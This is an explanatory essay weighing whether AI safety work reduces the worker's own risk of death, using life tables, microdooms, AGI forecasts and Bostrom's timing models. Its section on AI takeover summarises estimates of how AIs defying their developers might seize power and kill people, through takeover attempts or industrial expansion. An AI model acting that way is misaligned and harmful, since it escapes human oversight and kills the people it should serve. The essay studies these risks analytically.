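# Whether Working on AI Safety Makes the Worker Personally Safer from AI

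## The question and the quantities it compares

AI safety is the effort to stop advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, which could include human extinction. The usual case for this work rests on the interests of everyone, both the billions of people alive now and the much larger number who might live later. A contributor is anyone who gives work, money or advocacy to making advanced AI safer. Contributors also have to live through whatever AI brings, so they can ask two questions about themselves. Does contributing lower their own chance of dying because of AI? And if AI turns out well, does having contributed leave them better off than neighbours who did nothing?

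Most of the worry is about AI systems that do not exist yet or are only now arriving. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. The transition is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence and reshapes society. A person's post-transition prospects are how well that person lives if the transition goes well, counting lifespan, wealth and influence.

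People argued about the private question around 2009 and 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, before AI safety was much of a field. *The mind-killer*, an early post, guessed that few readers would put humanity's chance of surviving the next hundred years above 95%, and that many might put it below 50%. The forum had just lifted a ban on discussing AGI. In a 2009 thread, *Optimal Strategies for Reducing Existential Risk*, readers discussed careers, and one recommended volunteering for or donating to the Singularity Institute, the Lifeboat Foundation or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Someone in the same thread tried to calculate what such work was worth to the person doing it, and someone proposed that those who had helped should be rewarded in the future out of gratitude.

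### Global risk and personal risk

Global risk is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. Personal risk is the probability that a given person dies or is gravely harmed because of AI.

Researchers who study large disasters have long drawn this distinction. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) measured a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would hurt each of them) and its probability. A risk to one person can be as intense as a risk to the species. Bostrom's examples of a "terminal" outcome for an individual include death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison. He calls a risk existential if it is both global and terminal, meaning that it would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or drastically and permanently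 reduce its potential. In one of his examples, a superintelligence's makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Global and personal risk can differ greatly. Suppose AI has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of killing everybody on one particular day ten years from now, and no chance on any other day. A 90-year-old and a 5-year-old face the same global risk, but each can die in the catastrophe only if they are still alive that day. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which lists American death rates for 2023 at every age, gives the odds of that.

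| | Chance of living ten more years | Global risk | Personal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 90 | 5.2% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Woman of 90 | 9.0% | 10% | 0.9% |
| Boy of 5 | 99.8% | 10% | just under 10% |
| Girl of 5 | 99.9% | 10% | just under 10% |

The boy's personal risk is about nineteen times the old man's, mostly because of the date. If the dangerous day falls one year from now, the man of 90 has an 84% chance of being alive then, and his personal risk rises to 8.4%. If it falls thirty years from now, his risk is close to zero, while the boy's is still about 9.7%. Converting global risk into personal risk therefore requires an estimate of when the danger will come. The table also uses 2023 death rates throughout. Better medicine in the meantime would raise the old man's risk by keeping more people his age alive to face the danger.

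Age is only one reason personal risk can differ from global risk. Personal risk can be higher because AI could ruin or end one person's life without a catastrophe for humanity. Similarly, in Bostrom's scheme, humanity can recover from a conventional world war, but many of the people caught up in it cannot. Personal risk can also be lower, because his definition of existential risk includes futures where human life goes on but humanity's potential is permanently lost. Someone who cared only about staying alive might be unharmed in such a future.

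Both are subjective probabilities, meaning the best estimates someone can make from present knowledge. Unlike the life table, the 10% cannot be based on counted deaths, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate.

### Units small enough for one person

One contributor among thousands will not move the global risk from 10% to 9%. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, measures smaller effects in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. The change is absolute, so averting one microdoom lowers a risk of 20% to 19.9999% and a risk of 70% to 69.9999%.

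The corresponding unit for one person's risk is the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, which Ronald Howard introduced in his work on decision analysis. According to Social Security Administration figures, a 5-year-old American boy faces about 159 micromorts a year from all causes, and a 90-year-old man about 159,000.

In the simplest case, where the catastrophe would kill everyone and a person is certain to be alive when it comes, each microdoom averted lowers that person's risk of death by one micromort. In the example of the dangerous day ten years off, it lowers the boy's risk by very nearly a full micromort and the 90-year-old man's by about a twentieth of one.

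The conversion is complicated because microdooms measure total existential risk, not risk per year or per decade, as a commenter under the microdooms post pointed out. Two people can agree on how much some work lowers the danger over the next ten years and still disagree about how many microdooms it averts, because they disagree about how long the dangerous period will last. Only the risk within the contributor's lifetime counts toward their own safety. Someone who dies in 2080 is no safer because of a microdoom averted in 2150, even though it matters as much to humanity as any other.

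The value of averting a microdoom also depends on whose interests one counts. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* multiplies one in a million by the eight billion people now alive and gets roughly 8,000 present lives. This calculation fits a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) contrasts this view with an impersonal perspective that extends to all possible future generations. He observes that an individual's chance of death is prominent in the person-affecting view, while existential risk becomes a central concern in the impersonal one.

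Self-interest is much narrower than either. Of those 8,000 expected lives, the contributor's own share is at most one millionth of one life. The case for working on AI safety for one's own sake is therefore eight billion times weaker than the case for doing it for everyone alive today, though the two are easy to confuse. The different standards can even lead to opposite choices. *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, another forum post, describes a coin-flip gamble on AGI that might make sense to a strictly selfish person. An altruist would find the same gamble abhorrent because it risks an immense number of future lives to benefit the relatively few people whom an earlier AGI would help.

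### From one person's work to that person's own prospects

A contributor's work changes the global risk; the change in global risk alters the contributor's own risk; the work brings private costs and benefits of its own; and the contributor may live differently from other people after a successful transition. In rough algebra, the gain to the contributor is

gain = g × a × V − c + s × w

Here g is the amount by which the work lowers the global risk, a is the chance that the contributor would be alive and among the victims if the catastrophe happened, and V is how much the contributor would lose from it. The term c is the work's private drawbacks minus its private benefits. In the last term, which covers the good outcome, s is the chance that the transition goes well and the contributor lives to see it, and w is how much better the contributor's life is then because they helped.

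Any effect on safety depends on g, the difference made by adding one more contributor to those already at work. The difficulty, raised in the opening post of *Optimal Strategies for Reducing Existential Risk*, is how much less the next person would accomplish if you turned the job down. If that person is nearly as good, g is close to zero even when the job is important. It can also be negative. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* quotes a speaker who raises the possibility that well-meant warnings about AI helped DeepMind and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, and sped up AI progress as a whole. The speaker does not vouch for this or say that the result was clearly bad, but the possibility means we can't assume that g is positive.

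V could be very large. If superintelligence brings cures for most diseases and for ageing, as Bostrom thinks it might, a person who dies in a catastrophe loses far more than the few decades in today's life table. This is why some people expect the private case for safety work to succeed even if g is tiny.

The worker's personal losses come in forms unrelated to AI. *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, a LessWrong post from 2010, argues that when someone gives a great deal of money and effort to an unusual cause, their friends, partner and children get less, notice and respond, while each of the billions who benefit gains a tiny amount and does nothing in return. Its evidence is thin. It relies on personal experience, including a report of one person whose partner pressed for less involvement, and on studies of status and romantic spending that bear on the claim only indirectly. Commenters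 replied that people will resent any pursuit that takes one's attention elsewhere, and that one can choose one's company. Both replies seem right, but neither removes the loss for a person whose family is unconvinced.

"Contributing" includes technical research, policy work, donations, advocacy and safety work inside the companies that build AI, and each affects the quantities in the formula differently. A donor has less money afterwards, which could matter if savings count for a lot after the transition. An employee of an AI company may end up richer, but may also help the company move faster. An advocate risks seeming strange to acquaintances and may never learn whether anyone listened. One suggestion in *Optimal Strategies for Reducing Existential Risk* shows how the interests of the cause and the individual can conflict in a single choice. If thirty people who plan to donate their money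 all take high-risk, high-reward careers, the group can expect to raise more than if they had all taken steady jobs, but most of them might well end up poorer than they would have been at a law firm.

### A benefit that nobody can keep to themselves

Lower global risk is a public good, a benefit that everyone receives whether or not they contributed to it. Economists usually define public goods by two properties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates them with two neighbours. A streetlight is non-excludable because if Bob pays for it, he cannot stop Sally from benefiting. National defence is also non-excludable, and it is non-rivalrous because Sally's protection takes nothing away from Bob's. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that reductions in existential risk are global public goods, so the market may supply too little of them.

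A free rider is someone who enjoys a public good without contributing to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, people are tempted to free ride when their benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, contributing would probably leave them worse off, and their choice has little influence on everyone else's. A participant in the 2009 thread pointed out that the others would get all the benefits of a good outcome from advanced AI even if they did nothing to help. The formula above leaves out the safety produced by other people because contributors and free riders receive it alike. It includes salary, friendships, strained marriages and any later reward because those affect only the contributor.

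### Three questions that people run together

The topic involves three questions: whether AI threatens a given person, whether that person's work lowers the threat, and whether self-interest alone would justify the work. The answers are largely independent, and much confusion comes from mistaking an answer to one for an answer to another.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom believes that AI threatens him. In *Full speed ahead*, he writes at 58 about his prospects of reaching 65 without first dying in an AI catastrophe. He also believes that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has more influence on those prospects than almost anyone else. These beliefs are compatible, because a person can be in great danger from AI and have almost no power over it.

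A researcher could avert several microdooms, worth tens of thousands of lives on the person-affecting calculation, and still end up personally worse off because of the work's downsides for them. That would not be an objection to doing the work. One reader of the 2009 thread asked why anyone assumed the people in it were selfish, and many contributors today would likewise say they do the work for other people or for their children.

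The work can also benefit the worker for reasons unrelated to danger. Another comment in *Optimal Strategies for Reducing Existential Risk* described being a "risk-reducer" as a personal gain at the time, because the other people in the movement were nice, clever and good for one's motivation, and because a capable person might substantially improve their own prospects. Only the last reason concerns safety, and it holds only if the person's g is large enough.

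## How likely a given person is to die from AI

AI could cause several kinds of catastrophe, and some of them would leave most people alive. To estimate personal risk, list the kinds. For each one, multiply the chance that it happens during the person's life by the chance that it then kills that person, and add up the results:

personal risk = (p₁ × d₁) + (p₂ × d₂) + (p₃ × d₃) + …

Each p is the chance that one kind of catastrophe happens while the person is alive, and each d is the chance that it kills them if it does. In an invented example, a woman faces a 4% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone and a 10% chance of an AI-assisted epidemic that kills one person in fifty. The first adds 4 percentage points to her risk of dying from AI, and the second adds 10% × 2%, or 0.2 points. The epidemic makes up less than a twentieth of her risk even though it is more than twice as likely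 to happen.

Risk analysts use a similar formula: risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, applies it to humanity, where the exposure is all human life from some date in the next decade until the sun burns out. For one person, the exposure is one life. Benthall also objects that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard. Adding up separate kinds of catastrophe helps a little, because you have to specify each one.

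Most published guesses at the probability of AI catastrophe, known in the industry as p(doom), can't be used directly in the formula. Scribner (2026) collected several in *Here's how AI could kill us all*: 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said 10% to 20% but added that anybody who gives such numbers is making a wild guess. Some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control that many people might live through. Without a date, it is also impossible to work out who would still be alive when the catastrophe happened.

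In September 2026, the head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. If that is right, anyone who would otherwise live another ten years has a personal risk above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support the number and that it gives a guess the authority of science. That is a good reason to distrust the number's precision, but not a reason to think the true risk is higher or lower. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, says that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view in some circles, but does not adopt that view.

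### Two early models

In 2022 a 23-year-old British man, writing under a pseudonym on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared his chance of dying from AI with his chance of dying from anything else. He wanted to show that AI endangers people alive today, so people can take it seriously without caring about distant generations. He took the probability of AGI arriving in each year from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and the 7.9% chance that AGI leads to catastrophe once it arrives from a report by Joseph Carlsmith. He took his chances of dying from other causes from British life tables.

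He calculated a 3.7% chance of dying from AI in the thirty years to 2052 and a 5.3% chance of dying from natural causes. He divided 3.7% by the combined 9% and concluded that if he died in that period, there was a 41% chance that AI would be the cause. Dividing 3.7% by 7.9% shows that he assumed about a 47% chance of AGI arriving by 2052.

The writer nostalgebraist raised two objections. The first was that the spreadsheet counted some deaths twice. For natural causes, it multiplied the death rate at each age by the chance of reaching that age. It skipped this step for AI, so it included AI deaths at ages the man might not have reached. This error would make the estimate useless for a man of 90, but its effect is small for a man of 23. Only about 5% of men that age die of natural causes within the thirty years, so the error can't have inflated the 3.7% by more than about 0.2 points.

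The second objection was to the 41% figure. Dying young is unlikely even on these assumptions, and people who do die young tend to die of causes that are common at their age. By the same reasoning, a young man could show that a bus is far more likely than Alzheimer's disease to cause his early death, but this would be a poor reason to stop worrying about Alzheimer's. According to nostalgebraist, the statistic would be a proper guide only for someone who valued every year until 2052 equally and placed no value on life afterwards. The author largely agreed, and said he didn't think self-interest justified safety work anyway. But he pointed out that an early death takes away more years of life. Someone who avoids Alzheimer's will soon die of something else, whereas someone who avoids being killed by a bus at 23 probably has another sixty years.

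I think nostalgebraist was right about the 41%, and that the 3.7% is the number worth keeping.

Carlsmith's 7.9% was for existential catastrophe, and his main concern was that humanity would lose power, which is different from everybody dying. The model treated the two as the same and so set d at 1 without an argument. The estimate may also have been too low, because Carlsmith more than doubled his own probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 after first sharing the report, and the young man's personal guess was that AGI would bring a 25% risk.

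Another reader disliked having an AI forecast on the same chart as life tables, which are based on counts of real deaths. If the AI figure is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the 41% could be anything from about 6% to 87%. The author answered that life tables are forecasts too, since they assume that today's death rates will continue. That is true, but for a healthy man of 23 their margin of error is far smaller than a factor of ten.

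In 2023 another pseudonymous forum user, an American born in 2001, built a simulation that also covered what happens to people who survive AGI. It drew a date for AGI at random, checked whether the person lived that long, then drew whether AGI killed everyone and, if not, whether and when medicine solved ageing. Repeating this many times gave the chance of each ending:

| Outcome for an American born in 2001 | Chance |
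|---|---|
| Dies before AGI arrives | 10% |
| Dies from AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever solves ageing | 11% |
| Survives AGI, but dies before ageing is solved | 1% |
| Lives to see ageing solved | 43% |

The dates came from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, and had a median of 2034. The author estimated the chance of surviving AGI, and called the estimate relatively pessimistic. It rose with time and levelled off at 98%. The author also assumed an 80% chance that humanity, if it survived, would eventually solve ageing, after an average wait of five years. A commenter called that last assumption extremely wild, since experiments on ageing have to wait for people to age. This is a strong objection to the 43%, but it doesn't affect the 35%.

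The author then tried inputs closer to conventional opinion, and for most people the chance of death from AGI fell to between 1% and 4%. In the new inputs, the chance that AGI kills everyone fell from 15% for an AGI built in 2023 to 1% for one built in 2060. AGI also came later, though the author describes the new timelines as twice as long in one place and three times as long in another. The stated median of 2056 is consistent with three times as long, because the old median was eleven years away and the new one was thirty-three.

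On the new danger curve, an AGI built in 2034 has about a 7% chance of killing everyone, and one built in 2056 has just over a 1% chance. The later date removes most of the danger because the author assumed that people would use the extra years to make AI safer. The 1% to 4% range is therefore not very reassuring for anyone who doubts that assumption.

### What the forecasts of 2026 change

Two sets of forecasts from 2026 give very different dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. If it does, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it arrives by the end of 2039, 50% by the end of 2050 and 75% by the end of 2065. AGI here means a system that does at least 90% of the economically useful desk work in every profession better than a very good human professional,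 at no more than five times the cost.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to advance much further and much sooner, with a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as before. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but they think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusion.

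We can put both forecasts into the 2022 model and keep its 7.9%. We first have to multiply the expert panel's figures by 80%, which gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between those points gives 48% by 2056, thirty years from now.

| Forecast of when AGI arrives | Chance of AGI in the period | Chance of death from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 model, thirty years to 2052 | 47% | 3.7% |
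| Forecasting Research Institute, thirty years to 2056 | 48% | 3.8% |
| Lifland and colleagues, to the end of 2027 | 35–65% | 2.8–5.1% |
| AGI certain to arrive within the period | 100% | 7.9% |

The expert panel of 2026 gives almost the same answer that the young man got in 2022. With Lifland and colleagues' dates, the risk over the next thirteen months is about as high as the risk he calculated for thirty years. The last row shows the maximum, because a model that assumes a 7.9% danger from AGI can't produce a personal risk above 7.9%, however soon AGI comes. Using the young man's guess of 25% instead would roughly triple every figure in the last column. For a 23-year-old, who will probably be alive whenever AGI arrives, how dangerous AGI is therefore matters more than whether it comes in 2027 or 2047.

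An old person's risk depends heavily on when AGI arrives. Under the panel's forecast, a 90-year-old American man will probably die before AGI exists, so his risk of dying from it is well under 1%. If AGI has an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027, his risk is about 3%, which isn't far below a young boy's.

These dates will probably move again. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* reports that three well-known forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, moved their AGI dates later during 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier in 2026.

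### Disasters that leave survivors

Extinction kills everyone, so d is 1 for every person, regardless of wealth or location. In smaller disasters, d varies from person to person, and its average can be tiny.

The word "catastrophe" covers outcomes with very different death tolls. *Prioritizing risks from AI* surveyed 272 experts, and respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years from each of 18 types of AI risk. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, or if it killed nobody but cost more than $100 billion. A million deaths is about one person in eight thousand worldwide. A 10% chance of that many deaths adds about 12 micromorts to the average person's risk, slightly less than a 5-year-old American boy faces from all causes in a month.

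Similarly, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts predicted that this risk would rise substantially if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, passed certain tests of ability. An epidemic that killed exactly 100,000 people would kill one person in 80,000 worldwide. But both thresholds are minimums, and most of the personal risk probably lies in the few cases that go far beyond them.

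The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses a much higher threshold, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's forecast depends heavily on how fast AI improves between now and 2030.

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

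For someone who would otherwise live until 2050 in the world of rapid progress, the 5% chance of catastrophe means an average 0.5% risk of death if the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, and a 5% risk if it would kill everyone. In an earlier forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12% and the chance of extinction from AI at 3%. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, said about 2% and 0.4%. Both groups apparently thought that most AI catastrophes of this size would leave survivors, which hints at a personal risk below 5%. Vermeer also argues, in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, that killing everyone would be hard.

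Disasters that fall short of extinction can also pose a greater risk to an individual than extinction does. A reader of the 2022 post estimated a 0.39% chance each year of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, and a 50% chance that a given Briton would die in it. Over thirty years the risk of death comes to about 5.5%, which is more than the young man's risk from AI and slightly more than his risk from natural causes. The author added a caveat to his post that he had been thinking about extinction, where he expected AI to be the main risk, and had applied the same ranking to his own risk of death.

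The nuclear example also shows how much location matters, since the 50% would be far too high for someone in Uruguay. Age and money should matter too. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked what might cause the first major AI harms, forecasters most often named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. A long power cut, for example, is more dangerous for an 80-year-old on a home oxygen machine than for a healthy young adult, and a rich family can buy a generator or leave. These differences are hard to quantify because the estimates of AI deaths are for humanity as a whole.

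### If AI takes over

Expert guesses about d differ most openly for AI takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt considers a future where AIs that defy their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people then alive would die, on average, and that there would be a 25% chance of human extinction.

The largest part of this comes from industrial expansion. AIs with all the power might keep building factories and power plants until they boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for materials, and people would die as a side effect. But Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. An AI might accept that if it cared about humans even slightly, or if it expected some other civilisation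 to reward it for keeping them alive. Greenblatt puts the chance that some such motive exists at 85%, and the chance that it exists and is enough at around 70%. After some adjustments, he estimates that industrial expansion would kill about 30% of people.

The remaining deaths have other causes. An AI might kill large numbers of people to improve its chances of taking over, and earlier failed attempts by other AIs could kill many more. Greenblatt expects takeover attempts to kill about a quarter of people in the cases where industry doesn't cause extinction. He also sees a small chance that AIs actively want people dead, or want to alter their minds so drastically that it amounts to killing them.

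The 85% estimate is the weak point. One reader put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10% to 15%, because an AI that had learned to care about humans in the right way probably wouldn't have taken over. If that reader is right, industrial expansion alone would kill most people. A commenter on an earlier forum post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, gave a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate.

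Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, thinks a middling death toll is unlikely. He expects that people would fight back if they saw the oceans starting to boil, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also argues that societies hold out until their defences fail and then collapse quickly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and armies protect civilians until the armies lose. He gives superintelligence a 63% chance of killing under 1% of people, an 8% chance of killing between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of killing everyone or leaving only a few survivors in something like a zoo. If AI takes over, he expects about 89% of people to die. That figure is consistent with the others if takeovers make up the last two outcomes, 37% in all, and about half of people die in the 1% to 99% outcome.

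For an individual, this disagreement is smaller than it looks. If the chance of an AI takeover during your life is 10%, your risk of dying in it is 5% by Greenblatt's estimate and 8.9% by Levin's. Published guesses about whether a catastrophe will happen differ by far more.

However, Levin's account changes who has reason to prepare. If he is right, a cabin with a year's food is useful mainly in the small range of disasters that kill some people and spare others. Greenblatt's account includes more such disasters, but in some of them the survivors live because an AI has chosen to shelter them, and owning a cabin might not affect that choice.

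### One lifetime and the centuries after it

Someone who wants to protect humanity's long-term future has to think about dangers that no contributor alive today expects to face. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes the risk in one period, such as a century, from the cumulative risk over many. If the risk is r in each century, the chance of at least one existential catastrophe in N centuries is

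cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

A risk of 1% per century adds up to 63% over a hundred centuries, but most of that risk is irrelevant to a person who will be dead by 2100.

The usual argument for reducing existential risk depends heavily on the period over which the risk is measured. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad replies that this reduction is much bigger than it sounds. To have even that tiny chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep its risk below about two in a million in every century, whereas many who make this argument put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. People today can also do little about the risk hundreds of thousands of years from now.

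The long-term value of surviving this century therefore depends on the risk in later centuries. If it stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect to last about four more centuries. If it is 1%, humanity can expect about 99. If it soon falls to almost nothing for good, as some longtermists hope, the future could be immensely long. A contributor aged 40 gets the same protection in all three cases.

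If the 2023 simulation is right about ageing, personal and long-term interests would overlap more, because a person who no longer aged would still face whatever risk remained in later centuries. At a risk of 1% per century, someone who lived another thousand years would have nearly a 10% chance of facing an existential catastrophe.

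## When delaying AI lowers the global risk but raises one's own

Some safety work makes AI safer by delaying it. A campaign for a pause does this on purpose, while a tax on data centres or a limit on chip exports may do it as a side effect. The delay gives researchers more time to find and fix dangers, but people keep dying in the meantime. Someone who dies of a stroke during the delay gains nothing from the safer AI, and an earlier version might have worked and prevented the stroke.

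### A test for one year of delay

Suppose AI is ready today and has a probability P of killing everyone. If developers wait a year, that probability falls by d. A particular person has a probability m of dying during the year from causes other than AI.

If AI arrives today, this person reaches the good outcome with probability 1 − P. If it arrives in a year, they have to survive the year first, so the probability is (1 − m)(1 − P + d). Waiting improves their chances only if

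(1 − m)(1 − P + d) > 1 − P

which rearranges to

d > m(1 − P) / (1 − m)

The table shows how large d has to be when P is 20%.

| | Chance of dying within the year | Reduction in AI risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Boy of 5 | 0.016% | 0.013 percentage points |
| Young adult | 0.1% | 0.08 points |
| Person of about 80 | 5% | 4.2 points |
| Man of 90 | 15.9% | 15.1 points |

If a year's delay cuts the risk from 20% to 18%, the young adult's chance of reaching the good outcome rises from 80% to 81.9%, while the 80-year-old's falls to 77.9%. The 80-year-old's chance of dying because of AI drops from 20% to 17.1%, but a 5% chance of dying before AI arrives more than cancels the gain.

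Delay can't help a person whose chance of dying within the year is higher than P, even if the delay would make AI perfectly safe. For the 90-year-old man, this is the case whenever P is below 15.9%. If P is 90%, though, the 80-year-old needs P to fall by only about half a percentage point for delay to help, because someone who would probably die in the launch loses little by risking death beforehand.

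The test assumes that waiting makes the world safer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce other existential risks, such as those from synthetic biology, so delaying it leaves humanity exposed to them for longer. Delay tends to lower the total risk if AI accounts for a large share of it, and to raise it if AI's share is small. Bostrom adds that a badly run pause could push AI projects into less cooperative countries, or let better chips accumulate so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. If waiting increases the risk, it leaves both young and old worse off.

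### Bostrom's 97%

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence examines the arguments for and against delay in detail. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. He sets aside stranger considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation, and takes the person-affecting view, a surprising choice for a philosopher known for defending the interests of future generations. He told readers on LessWrong that he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible one.

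His simplest model has two options, launching now or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, which is roughly the worldwide life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would still die in accidents, but at that rate they would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

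(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The general formula is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence gives people only 20 extra years and life is no better, it falls to 33%.

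The 97% is easy to mistake for a level of risk that is acceptable under the model. When a critic described it that way, Bostrom replied that it shows only what happens to life expectancy under the stated assumptions. At a risk of 96%, for example, life expectancy rises from 40 years to 56, but only because the average combines a 4% chance of living 1,400 years with a 96% chance of dying immediately.

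The comparison is also with never launching, whereas most safety work that slows AI down only delays the launch. Launching now can be better than never launching and still much worse than launching a year later. In this model, the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so even at a risk of 97%, they would do better to wait a year if that cut the risk by more than 0.08 percentage points.

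### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model therefore looks for the best date. He assumes that safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. At 10% a year, a risk of 20% falls to 18%, then to 16.2%, and so on. If p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which it shrinks (minus the natural logarithm of one minus the yearly fraction), the wait that gives the longest life expectancy is

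t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. These are some of the results:

| Yearly safety progress | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
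| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The published table lists 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4. A reader on LessWrong caught the mistake by recalculating the figure.

The formula is closely related to the one-year test. Waiting is worthwhile at the start if the risk is falling by more than m₀(1 − p₀) − m₁ a year. Subtracting m₁ lowers the threshold slightly to account for the ordinary life people enjoy while they wait. With a risk of 20%, the threshold is about 1.9 percentage points a year. Safety progress of 10% a year lowers the risk by about 2.1 points a year at first, so waiting is barely worth it and the best wait is only eight months. Long waits make sense when the risk is high and progress is fairly slow. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and waiting achieves little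 if there is almost none.

These results are for an average person, and individuals differ a great deal. With a risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, someone with a constant yearly death rate of 5% should want to wait 4.3 years, while someone with a constant rate of 1% should want to wait about 17. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less time to wait or less to lose.

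Bostrom then adds three refinements. The first is discounting, which gives less weight to later benefits. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life 24 years from now counts about half as much as one today, and years centuries away count for almost nothing. The second assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. The third reduces the value of extra years for people who already have many. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately, even though it leaves their life expectancy unchanged. He uses a curve from health economics on which 35 times as many years are worth about 14 times as much.

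| Best wait, adding one refinement at a time | Risk 20%, progress 10% | Risk 50%, progress 10% | Risk 50%, progress 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 8 months | 9.4 years | no wait |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| And life twice as good afterwards | no wait | 6.7 years | no wait |
| And diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

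Discounting lengthens the wait here because it reduces the value of future benefits but not the danger of dying soon. If life after the launch would be vastly better than life now, discounting shortens the wait, since impatient people want the better life sooner. A better life after the launch also shortens the wait, but only up to a point, because even a perfect future is worthless to someone killed before reaching it. In the middle column, the launch in the final version of the model still carries a 21% chance of killing everybody.

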